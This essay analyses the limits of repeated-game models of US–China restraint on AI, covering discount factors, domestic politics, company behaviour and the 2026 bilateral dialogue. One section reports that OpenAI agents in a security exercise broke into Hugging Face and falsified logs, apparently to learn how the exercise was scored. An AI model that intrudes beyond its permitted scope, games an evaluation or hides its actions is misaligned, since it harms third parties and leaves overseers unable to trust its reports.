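# Limits of Repeated-Game Models of United States–China AI Restraint

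## How a repeated game explains restraint without an enforcer

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice again and again, and each can base its decision on what the other did before. Since the 1980s, political scientists have used repeated games to explain how rival states can hold back from harming each other when no higher authority can punish cheating. They argue that each side passes up a quick gain today because taking it would sacrifice later cooperation that is worth more.

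The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and people who fear dangerous AI systems would like the repeated-game argument to apply to the two countries. Each government would limit what its laboratories build, expecting the other to do the same, with nobody enforcing the bargain. Restraint here means that a state holds back AI development or use that it could pursue, or makes others hold back, expecting its rival to do the same. Racing means developing AI as fast as possible regardless of what the rival does.

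### One round

The usual starting point is the prisoner's dilemma. Here the players are the US and Chinese governments, and each chooses to hold back or race without first seeing the other's choice. The table lists the US payoff first and China's second.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **United States races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If one player races while its rival holds back, the player that races gets T (temptation, 5 here) and the rival gets S (the "sucker's payoff", 0). If both hold back, each gets R (reward, 3), and if both race, each gets P (punishment, 1). These invented figures are meant to cover everything a government cares about in an outcome, from military advantage and money to the danger of an accident. The game is a prisoner's dilemma because T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S. The second condition means that two players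 cannot do better by taking turns cheating each other than by both holding back.

If China holds back, the United States gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore better for the United States whatever China does. China faces the same payoffs, so it races too. Each gets 1, though both would have preferred the 3 that each would get if both held back.

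Talking beforehand does not help, because a promise does not change the payoffs. If some authority fined every racer a little more than 2, both sides would hold back, because racing would yield less than 3 against a rival that holds back and less than 0 against one that races. Courts penalize companies that break contracts, but no authority does this for Washington and Beijing, and the American government does not want one to. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, as saying that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) Any restraint therefore has to come from the two players' own interests.

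### The same choice, again and again

Now suppose the two governments face this table in every period, and neither can foresee a last period. If both knew which period was the last, they would race in it, since no later period would follow. Restraint in the period before could not prevent that, so they would race then too, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier period back to the first.

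The discount factor, written δ, is how much a government values a payoff one period ahead relative to the same payoff now, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is the product of the government's patience, which is the weight it gives to next period's results if that period comes, and the chance that the two sides will face the same choice again. If patience is 0.95 and the chance of another round is 0.8, δ is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. A payoff two periods ahead is weighted by δ × δ, and so on. Writers on the subject call the weight of all those later dealings on today's choice the shadow of the future.

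Suppose both sides follow a rule called grim trigger, under which each holds back until it sees the other race, then races forever. Would either gain by cheating?

A government that keeps holding back gets R every period:

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

because the series 1 + δ + δ² + … adds up to 1 / (1 − δ). A government that races gets T once. From the next period on the rival races, the best answer to which is racing, so the cheat gets P forever after:

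T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ)

Holding back is at least as good when

R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ)

Multiply both sides by (1 − δ), which is positive:

R ≥ T(1 − δ) + δP

The right-hand side is T − δ(T − P). Rearranging,

δ(T − P) ≥ T − R

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

The fraction on the right is the critical discount factor, the lowest δ at which grim trigger sustains restraint. In the base example it is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. At that value the two streams are worth exactly the same. Above it the future outweighs the temptation, and below it cheating wins:

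| δ | Hold back forever | Race now, mutual racing after | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.29 | 5.43 | race |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | equal |
| 0.8 | 15 | 9 | hold back |

Cheating gains 2 once (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later period (1 instead of 3). Because future payoffs are discounted, the next period's loss alone is worth less than today's gain, but all the later losses together are worth at least as much if the discount factor is 0.5 or higher. Delaying the cheating doesn't help, because the comparison is the same in every period before anyone has cheated.

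The threat must also be believable. Grim trigger meets this condition because once both sides expect racing forever, neither gains by holding back alone, which yields a payoff of 0 instead of 1. The pair of strategies is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by departing from it alone, even after a breach. Both players need a δ above the threshold, so restraint fails if either government is too impatient.

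It is also an equilibrium of this game, at every δ, for both sides to race forever whatever the other does, so the result shows only that restraint is possible.

A further discount applies if the arrangement could collapse for reasons neither side controls, such as a new administration disowning it. The effective discount factor is then δ multiplied by the probability that the arrangement survives to the next period, and it has to clear the same threshold. If δ is 0.76 and the survival probability is 0.6, the effective factor is about 0.46, and restraint fails in the base example even though both governments are fairly patient.

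### What a period is

A period in the model is the response lag, the time a side needs to notice a breach and respond to it, rather than a fixed calendar year. The lag sets the length of the period because the cheating side keeps collecting T until the other responds, and its payoff then falls to P. Suppose one government secretly begins training a system it had undertaken not to build, and the other needs nine months to find out and three more to get its own programme back to full speed. The period is then one year, regardless of how often the two leaders meet during that time.

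The length of the detection lag therefore directly affects δ. Suppose both governments value results a year away at 0.8 of results now. With a three-month lag, δ is the fourth root of 0.8, about 0.95, and restraint is easy to sustain. With a one-year lag it is 0.8. With three years it is 0.51, barely enough, and with four it is 0.41 and restraint collapses, though the governments are equally patient in every case. (The payoffs all grow in the same proportion as the period lengthens, so the threshold stays at 0.5.) Faster detection raises δ just as more patience would, which is why so much writing on arms control, and now on AI, focuses on verification.

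Political scientists borrowed this reasoning from mathematicians and economists. Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) describes two tournaments in which computer programs submitted by entrants played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A very short program called tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, won both. Axelrod also used the argument to explain the tacit truces between enemy units in the trenches of the First World War. He and Robert Keohane then applied it to relations between states in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985), where "anarchy" means the lack of a world government. The essay lists what makes the shadow of the future effective: long time horizons, regular stakes, reliable information about what others do and quick feedback when it changes. It also appeared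 in Kenneth Oye's edited collection *Cooperation under Anarchy* (1986), alongside case studies from security and economic affairs.

Those conditions came out of cases such as tariffs and weapons. AI may or may not meet them.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

As of late November 2026, the United States and China have not agreed on any limits to AI development. They have agreed to discuss AI's risks and to tell each other about serious incidents. According to the United States, they have also agreed on a principle about military use.

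The United States and China held an official dialogue on AI in May 2024, under the Biden administration, then went more than two years without another, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold a new one during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported, citing the Chinese foreign ministry. The first session took place in September during a round of trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's UDN, names Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as the chairmen.

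Days later the leaders met in Washington, and each government published its version of the outcome. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report, sets the two texts next to each other. They match closely, and both establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents. The White House says the next exchange will be "by November 2026", while China's State Council says "in November 2026". Stan points out that the American fact sheet does not define an incident. Before the summit, Trump had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", in a post that AFP quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

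Bessent described the plans for November in a speech in New York on the 10th. He expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. The dialogue carries no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

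The November exchange covered two separate events. The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the officials' dialogue was set for 27 November, according to UDN. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), whose title asks what the dialogue should take up next, still described the dialogue as upcoming. Any results from November up to that point therefore came from the leaders.

In the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Trump went further the next day, telling reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". NPR, in a report published by KJZZ as *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), found no details of what the guardrails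 would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

Bessent was more specific in a television interview that Reuters reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should go ahead without human involvement. That would count as restraint in the use of AI, but it leaves both countries free to build whatever they like, and Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". It would also be hard to enforce with a grim trigger strategy, since a rival can rarely see from outside whether a person or a program made a decision.

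Restraint in a repeated game does not require a signed agreement; the soldiers in Axelrod's trenches signed nothing. The lack of an agreed limit would therefore not by itself rule out that the two governments are quietly holding back in step, but their actions and statements suggest they are not. On 16 November, three days before Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on remote access to advanced chips, and Chinese ministries objected. Such controls are meant to slow the rival down, and Washington does not offer them as its half of an exchange. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), citing CBS News, reports that Trump also said "Whoever wins SI wins" at the press conference where he announced the guardrails. In the table, the two countries are much nearer to the cell where both race than to the one where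 both hold back.

The talks could supply information, so the incident channel matters even if the two governments never use it to discuss limits. A side that does not know what the other's laboratories are doing has a long response lag. Experts who talked to VOA, the American government's broadcaster, expected incident notification and little else. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first need rules requiring its own AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship allows.

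Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, wants the dialogue to go further and turn to what developers must do before they release a system. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* would postpone red lines and release restrictions until gradual confidence-building has restored some trust. Under either plan, a limit that one side could be seen to break is still to come, and without one there is no violation to set off the punishment in a grim-trigger strategy.

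### What such a model can be for

People put a model like this to at least three uses, and much of the quarrel over it comes from mixing them up.

One use of a repeated-game model is forecasting, such as predicting that Washington and Beijing will be holding back by 2030 because both have a discount factor (δ) above 0.5. Such a forecast is useful only if nearly everything in the model is right, including the payoffs, the discount factors and the identity of the players. It also has to explain why the players would reach the equilibrium with restraint, since racing forever is also an equilibrium.

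Another is numerical advice. From the base example and a yearly weight of 0.8, an adviser could conclude that inspections need only bring the response lag below about three years. But if the prize for racing alone is 9 instead of 5, the critical discount factor becomes (9 − 3) / (9 − 1) = 0.75, and the longest tolerable lag drops to about fifteen months. Nobody has measured the prize, so any limit an adviser calculates from it is also a guess.

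The third use of the model is to explain how rivals could hold back without anyone forcing them to, which counters the claim that such restraint is impossible in principle. The model also shows the direction of each factor's effect. A bigger temptation makes restraint harder, and quicker detection makes it easier. These directions are the same whether T is 5 or 9.

An objection to one use of the model can therefore leave another unaffected. If nobody can observe the payoffs, numerical advice is hard to justify, but the explanation is hardly affected. If the theory permits both restraint and racing, it cannot be used to forecast which will occur, though an adviser might still sensibly ask how to keep restraint among the possible outcomes. Some objections apply to the mechanism itself. Grim trigger works only because there is a later period in which to punish a breach, and there might be no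 such period if one successful breach could settle the contest for good.

Applying the repeated-game argument to the United States and China requires four assumptions. First, each state must act as a single player, so that when its government decides to hold back, the country does too. Second, someone must be able to observe the payoffs and discount factors, at least roughly. Third, players who could sustain restraint must reach that equilibrium rather than another one. Fourth, the stakes must stay constant or grow smoothly from one period to the next, which may not hold for AI.

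## Whether a state can be treated as one player

In the base example, each country is a single player that ranks four outcomes, picks a move and carries it out. Critics raise two objections, which people often confuse. One is that a country has no single ranking of the outcomes, because its agencies, parties and successive leaders want different things. The other is that private companies build the AI, so a government that chooses restraint may still fail to achieve it.

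These objections affect different parts of the model. If a country has no single ranking of outcomes, the modeler cannot assign the payoffs T, R, P and S. If companies may not follow their government, the payoffs can still be valid, but a country can break an arrangement without deciding to, and its rival has to work out how to interpret the breach.

### Whose preferences go into the table

Formal models of an AI race usually give each country one set of preferences. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, models a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically useful work. Two states choose between racing and pausing, and each weighs the prize for winning against the harm from a system that escapes control. Once both states think that harm would be great enough, pausing becomes the best choice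 for each. The model has only two players because the United States and China have most of the computing power and talent. That is a good reason to leave out other countries, but not to assume that either state has a single set of preferences.

The one-player assumption starts to matter when Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly see the cost as high. Their evidence is open letters from scientists, surveys and opinion polls. In one poll, 64% of Americans wanted nobody to develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But on 26 September 2026 Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and compared the warnings to "hoaxes" such as global warming, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), an Al Jazeera report that ChinaTechNews reposted. A model with one American player can include only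 one estimate of the danger, although the public's and the president's are far apart.

A vote does not always settle which policy a state prefers. Suppose three equal blocs in a legislature each rank three policies towards China. The blocs are hypothetical, though some real legislators would fit each one.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety bloc** | hold back together | race, sell no chips | race, sell chips |
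| **Trade bloc** | race, sell chips | hold back together | race, sell no chips |
| **Hawks** | race, sell no chips | race, sell chips | hold back together |

The safety and trade blocs both prefer holding back to racing without chip sales. The safety bloc and the hawks both prefer racing without sales to racing with sales. The trade bloc and the hawks both prefer racing with sales to holding back. Each policy therefore loses to another by two blocs to one, and no single set of payoffs can represent these majority preferences. If holding back is worth 3 and racing without sales is worth 2, then racing with sales must be worth less than 2, yet a majority prefers it to holding back. The policy the legislature adopts depends on who sets the order of the votes.

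The Marquis de Condorcet described such majority cycles in 1785, and Kenneth Arrow proved a more general result in 1951. Arrow's theorem covers rules that turn every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. If such a rule follows unanimous preferences and ranks any two options only by how people rank those two, then one person's preferences always determine the group ranking.

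Majority-vote cycles disappear if the options lie along one line, say from no limits to strict limits, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the middle voter's favourite then beats every other option in a majority vote, so a modeller could reasonably use that voter's payoffs. A debate about how large a training run to allow might meet these conditions, but the American debate about China does not, because it combines how fast to build AI with whether to sell chips to Beijing.

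### Two governments from the inside

The Treasury runs the American side of the AI dialogue. Bessent told an audience in New York that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reported. Trump made his remark about brakes on the day the two governments announced their channel for AI incidents. Three days later, he said of cooperation with China, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading", according to The Korea Times (*Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026).

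The split over chips is sharper. Bessent complained on television on 13 November that the Treasury, the State and Defense Departments and the Trade Representative had wanted for months to put a Singapore company, Megaspeed, on an export blacklist. Investigators suspect Megaspeed of passing Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, which it denies. But "Commerce has the pen", Bessent said, in Boston 25 News' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chip exports* (2026). According to a Washington Post report summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports*, Trump told Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, three times to seek tighter chip controls, and Lutnick pushed back, saying they would start a trade war. Commerce finally issued a rule on 16 November at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council.

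Hindustan Times' *Trump addresses Bessent-Lutnick rift amid Nvidia-China chip row* reports that Trump said one secretary wanted friendly relations with Beijing and the other wanted "a blow-up". He said he understood both, ruled out firing Lutnick, and excused the delay over Megaspeed as a way to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. Bessent wants both tighter chip controls and more talks about AI safety. Neither secretary's position is "race" or "hold back", and it is hard to say whose preferences should determine the American payoffs.

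Beijing does not seem to treat Washington as one player either. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks Chinese officials realise that divisions in the administration are producing the new curbs. She says in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that they should negotiate with the friendly part of Trump's team and hold off on new limits on rare-earth exports. Her advice is quite far from grim trigger, in which a breach by anyone in the other country sets off punishment of the whole country, because retaliation could hurt the people in Washington whom Beijing wants to win.

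Robert Putnam's "Diplomacy and Domestic Politics" (1988) gives the standard account of how domestic politics limits international bargaining. In it, a negotiator plays two games at once, one against the foreign counterpart and one against the people at home whose consent a deal needs. The deals those people would accept form the negotiator's "win-set", and the two sides can agree only where their win-sets overlap. Suppose limits on AI range from 0 (none) to 10 (a complete halt). If the Americans whose consent matters would accept anything from 0 to 3, and their Chinese counterparts anything from 2 to 6, a deal between 2 and 3 is possible. If an election shrinks the American range to 0 to 1, no deal is possible, even if both leaders want one as much as before.

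Putnam also distinguished voluntary defection, where a government breaks its word because it gains by doing so, from involuntary defection, where it cannot win domestic approval for what it promised. The repeated game includes only the voluntary kind. His main case, the 1978 Bonn economic summit, shows that domestic division can also help cooperation. Each government adopted policies that it would not have adopted alone, and it could do so because a minority inside it already favoured what the other governments wanted.

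Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said the American AI Action Plan had made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. The plan opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". If the participant was right, American talk of racing weakens the Chinese officials most likely to hold back, and so changes the payoffs on which the Chinese government acts.

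Chinese agencies do not publicly blame each other, so outsiders have to infer their disagreements. In *Policy Making in China* (1988), a study of energy projects, Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg found that ministries and provinces of equal rank had to bargain because they could not give one another orders. AI policy shows signs of similar bargaining. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft rules for chatbots and other generative AI. Seven bodies, including the state planning commission and the science ministry, issued the final rules in July. These were milder than the draft and exempted systems that companies do not offer to the public.

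Provinces have their own interests. At a conference on urban policy in July 2025, Xi complained that local governments all chased the same projects, and asked whether every province had to go into AI, computing power and electric vehicles.

Chinese companies and planners also describe different goals. According to Transformer, the government's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, concerns the use of AI across industries and does not mention artificial general intelligence, a system as capable as people across the board. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build such a system. Roussel and colleagues recount that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued against an American pause by citing Alibaba's announcement of a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. An analyst who started from the planners' documents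 would have assigned China different payoffs.

The evidence of internal division is weaker for China than for the United States. It shows bargaining over domestic rules and industrial projects, but not two parts of the Chinese state working against each other over a deal with Washington. The closest example is from the week of the Shenzhen summit, when China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the new chip rules while Xi greeted Trump at the airport with a hug. That may have been a division of labour rather than a disagreement, and foreigners cannot easily tell which.

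### When the leader changes

A country's preferences can also change from one government to the next. Werbach (2025) writes in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* that Biden officials saw AI as a race the United States could lead but not necessarily win, while the second Trump administration thinks it can and should win. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. Being ahead for a while is worth far more to a government that expects the winner to take everything than to one that expects no finish line, so the election raised T in the table.

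Werbach sees more agreement between the Biden and Trump administrations than their rhetoric suggests, and one promise to China did outlast the president who made it. In late 2024 Biden and Xi committed to leaving any decision to launch nuclear weapons to humans. Two years later Trump and Xi made a similar but broader commitment covering major military operations. However, keeping that promise requires little sacrifice, since neither army wants a computer to start a war.

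The present arrangement depends heavily on two people. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem while he and Xi were "in charge of things". Trump is 80 and has two years left in office, and Xi is 73. Democrats take control of the House of Representatives in January 2027 and are signalling that they will press for stricter chip controls, William Yang of the International Crisis Group told NDTV. Some Democrats also want federal AI safety rules. JB Pritzker, the governor of Illinois, has asked the new Congress to mandate risk assessment, testing and monitoring, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*. The same party may therefore bring more restraint at home and more pressure on China, and a Chinese official would have trouble deciding whether that counts as cooperation.

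### Companies do the holding back

Even a united government would need companies to carry out its decision. In September 2026, American companies were holding back while the president refused to. OpenAI said on the 28th that it had delayed its latest model because its researchers had safety concerns. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model". Dario Amodei, chief executive of its rival Anthropic, had already called for the leading firms to slow down. The Korea Times reports these statements along with Trump's promise, also on the 29th, never to "stifle" the technology.

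These delays may have made the world safer, but they are not the kind of restraint the model requires. OpenAI did not make its delay depend on what Chinese laboratories were doing, and Washington could not offer the delay to Beijing in exchange for anything, because the company could have ended it the next day. The president prefers to leave the decision to the companies, and Mint's *Trump's AI game plan* quotes him as saying there should be "tremendous self-regulation". Six of the companies signed an accord at the White House that week, pledging to set up internal oversight and hire outside auditors, but CBS News describes it as voluntary and nonbinding.

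Companies also influence what the government wants. Transformer traces how American technology firms have used the idea of a race with China to win contracts and fend off regulation. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign against a California safety bill, arguing that it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission to the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than thirty times. A political fund that OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz launched in 2025 raised over $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry. The article is an argument as well as a history, and it acknowledges that some of these people believe what they say. The firms also disagree about export controls, which Nvidia calls misguided and Anthropic wants tightened. But if lobbying has raised the government's estimate of what it would gain by winning, then the value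 American officials assign to T partly reflects how persuasive companies that profit from racing have been.

China's government has more control over what its companies release. According to Werbach, companies must pass an assessment before offering a chatbot to the public and must enter their algorithms in a registry. The government's control over what they develop in private is less clear, because the 2023 rules exempt that work. Leading Chinese firms also publish the trained parameters of their models, so anyone can download and run them. Once a model is published, the government cannot recall it or undo any breach of a limit that the release caused.

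### An attack that no government ordered

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An agent is a system that works through a task on its own, for example by running programs and visiting websites. OpenAI had given these agents a security exercise. Nearly 700 of them took part in the attack and tried to hide it by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report that VOA cites. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and concluded in August that the agents had attacked mainly to find out how the exercise was scored. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July, but the company did not work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

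Nobody in Washington chose this intrusion, and apparently nobody at OpenAI did. It broke no agreement with China because none existed. But suppose the two countries had promised to keep out of each other's AI laboratories, and the agents had got into Alibaba's servers instead. For the first week, Chinese investigators would have seen doctored logs and an intrusion from an American company's machines. American officials could not have explained it, since OpenAI did not yet know about it. After a week, the explanation would have been that the company's software had acted on its own during a safety test, which a spy agency could also claim as cover.

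Suppose Beijing believes that in any given year there is a 5% chance of an accidental US attack and a 2% chance that Washington orders an attack that looks accidental. If an attack occurs, the probability that Washington ordered it is 2/7, or about 29%. An accident is still more likely, but the probability of a deliberate attack has risen about fourteenfold. Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* that AI systems are so opaque that governments find it hard to verify one another's intentions, so an accident also raises the fear of a strategic miscalculation. Even when the two governments see the same danger, each first asks whether a cooperative step would help the other.

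Excusing accidents only partly solves the problem. If Beijing overlooks every intrusion for which Washington denies responsibility, Washington can order intrusions and deny them, but if it overlooks none, one badly configured test can end the arrangement. Good information makes this dilemma less severe, and Xiao proposes that the two countries exchange reports on AI failures and accidents. Paul Triolo told VOA that an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in the other country would be a likely trigger for the new incident channel. Australia, a US ally, has already said that an OpenAI agent breached a government portal for health data. An ally will probably accept that such a breach was unintended more readily than a rival will.

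A company could also breach a limit on development by training a larger model than the agreement allows and telling its government late or not at all. The other government would find it very hard to tell whether the company had acted alone or its government was secretly racing.

### What this costs in the model

Call ε the probability, in each period, that an unordered breach or a new leader ends the arrangement, after which both sides race for good. Let V be the value of holding back under grim trigger. A government that holds back gets R now. In the next period it gets V again if the arrangement has survived, and mutual racing if it has not:

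V = R + δ[(1 − ε)V + εP / (1 − δ)]

A government that cheats still gets T + δP / (1 − δ). Racing forever, worth P / (1 − δ), is the least that either choice can lead to, so subtract it from both. What remains is (R − P) / (1 − δ(1 − ε)) for the government that holds back, and T − P for the cheat. Holding back is at least as good when

(R − P) / (1 − δ(1 − ε)) ≥ T − P

which rearranges to

δ(1 − ε) ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

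The threshold on the right is the same as before, and δ on the left has shrunk by the factor (1 − ε).

Suppose that a period is one year, δ = 0.9, each country has a 5% yearly risk of an unordered breach, and there is a 15% yearly risk that a change of leader in either country ends the arrangement. The arrangement survives a year with probability 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.767, so ε is about 0.23 and the effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.767 = 0.69. This is above the threshold of 0.5 in the base example, but below the threshold of 0.75 that applies if T is 9 instead of 5.

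| What can end the arrangement | Effective discount factor | Threshold 0.5 (T = 5) | Threshold 0.75 (T = 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | holds | holds |
| Unordered breaches only | 0.81 | holds | holds |
| Leadership change only | 0.77 | holds | barely holds |
| Both | 0.69 | holds | fails |

With the larger temptation, restraint survives either risk alone but not both together. These probabilities are invented, like the payoffs. But the 15% is a sensible order of magnitude, since it implies a 48% chance that leadership change ends the arrangement within a four-year presidential term.

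Accidents and elections also shorten the time available to catch a cheat. At a threshold of 0.75, the response lag can be as long as 2.7 years if δ is 0.9 a year and there are no other risks. If these risks lower the effective δ to 0.69, the lag can be at most about nine months. Inspectors would have to work more than three times as fast to make up for risks they can't control.

Assuming a constant 15% makes the arrangement look more durable than it is in one respect, because Trump's term ends on a known day in January 2029. If both governments were sure that his successor would disown the arrangement, his last year would be a known last period, and restraint would unravel backwards from there. To avoid this, both governments must see a real chance that the next president will keep the bargain, so it is worth involving the Democrats early.

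### How far a state can pass for one player

Economists treat a firm as a single player without believing that it has a single mind, and a modeller can do the same with a state if its decisions are much like those one person would make. Arrow's theorem suggests looking for such states where one person decides, since majority cycles cannot arise there. China under Xi, who has had no term limit since 2018, is closer to that than it was in the 1980s. American presidents also have wide powers over foreign policy. Bessent said after Shenzhen that everyone in the administration was "committed to following President Trump's instructions", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

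Treating a state as one player is more reasonable for some questions than for others. Armed forces obey orders, so the assumption suits decisions about keeping a human in charge of military operations. Selling chips abroad requires a licence from a government department, and the president got his way there after months of resistance. Private laboratories in the United States currently decide mostly for themselves what to train, as Congress has passed no comprehensive law on AI. A model with one American player is therefore most believable for limits on military use and least believable for limits on development, which matter most to people worried about dangerous AI. Having a single decision-maker also helps only if that person's preferences are stable, and Trump went from rejecting brakes on AI in September to promising joint guardrails in November.

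Others reply that division at home can make a promise easier to believe. Lisa Martin argued in *Democratic Commitments* (2000) that other states trust a government's word more when its legislature has regularly taken part in making the agreement, because the legislature will then help to carry it out. State AI laws in the United States offer a small example. In July 2026, Illinois became the third state, after New York and California, to regulate the most advanced models. Trump has tried for a year to remove such laws through an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, but none of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes. The Senate had already voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group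 CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A Chinese official can therefore count on these laws somewhat more than on anything Trump says, because Trump has tried to remove them and failed.

State laws would give the official only modest assurance. The Illinois law aims at transparency and at preventing catastrophes, which it defines as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 million in damage. It does not slow anyone down. State laws could still help with the incident channel to Beijing, because Washington must first hear about incidents itself, and the duty to report them may come from a state. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, withdrew a bill this year that would make AI companies report incidents and publish safety protocols, and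 that he plans to bring it back. The checks that make a promise hard to undo also make it hard to give, and they do not cover every promise. A president can leave a treaty without asking Congress, as Trump did with the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019.

Fiona McGillivray and Alastair Smith's "Trust and Cooperation through Agent-Specific Punishments" (2000) models cooperation between states whose leaders can change. In the model, a government that has suffered a breach refuses to cooperate while the leader responsible is in office and resumes cooperation once that leader is replaced. This gives citizens a reason to remove a leader who cheats, so leaders who fear removal have a reason not to cheat.

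Under this rule a new leader no longer ends the arrangement. In the worked case only the unordered breaches can still end it, so the effective discount factor goes back up to 0.81 and restraint looks safe even at T = 9. But the punishment now ends when the leader who cheated leaves office. Suppose, for simplicity, that the whole 15% is the yearly chance of that happening. Cheating brings an immediate gain of 6 (9 instead of 3), then a loss of 2 in each later year in which that leader is still in power and the arrangement would otherwise have lasted. Each such year has 0.81 × 0.85 = 0.69 times the weight of the one before, so the losses add up to 2 × 0.69 / 0.31, or about 4.5. This is less than the gain of 6, so cheating is the better choice for that leader.

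A fresh start with each leader therefore helps the two countries recover from a breach but does not by itself deter one. The missing 1.5 has to come from the leader's fear of losing office over a breach. That fear is currently weak in both countries. Trump cannot run again, so voters could punish only his party, and only the Communist Party's elite could remove Xi.

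## Why the payoffs of restraint and racing cannot be read off

Even if one leader ran each country permanently and every company obeyed, the model would still need each leader's payoffs. Every payoff in the worked examples so far is invented, and nobody has found a way to replace them with measurements.

### Amounts as well as a ranking

A ranking of the four outcomes is enough to analyze a single round, but a repeated game also requires the sizes of the gaps between them. Raising T, the payoff from racing while the other side restrains, from 5 to 9 doesn't change the ranking, but it raises the critical discount factor from 0.5 to 0.75, so two governments with a discount factor of 0.6 can no longer sustain restraint.

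These amounts are not dollars. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how to define them through gambles. Offer a government mutual restraint for certain, or a lottery in which it races alone with probability q and both countries race otherwise. Adjust q until the government does not care which it gets. Then

R = qT + (1 − q)P

which rearranges to

(T − R) / (T − P) = 1 − q

The left-hand side is the critical discount factor, so a government just willing to swap mutual restraint for an even chance of racing alone has a threshold of 0.5. If it would accept as little as a one-in-four chance, its threshold is 0.75.

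The model thus needs only one number about payoffs from each government and doesn't require comparing American satisfaction with Chinese satisfaction. But nobody can run the lottery that would measure these numbers, and Trump and Xi would have good reasons to answer falsely.

### What a lead is worth

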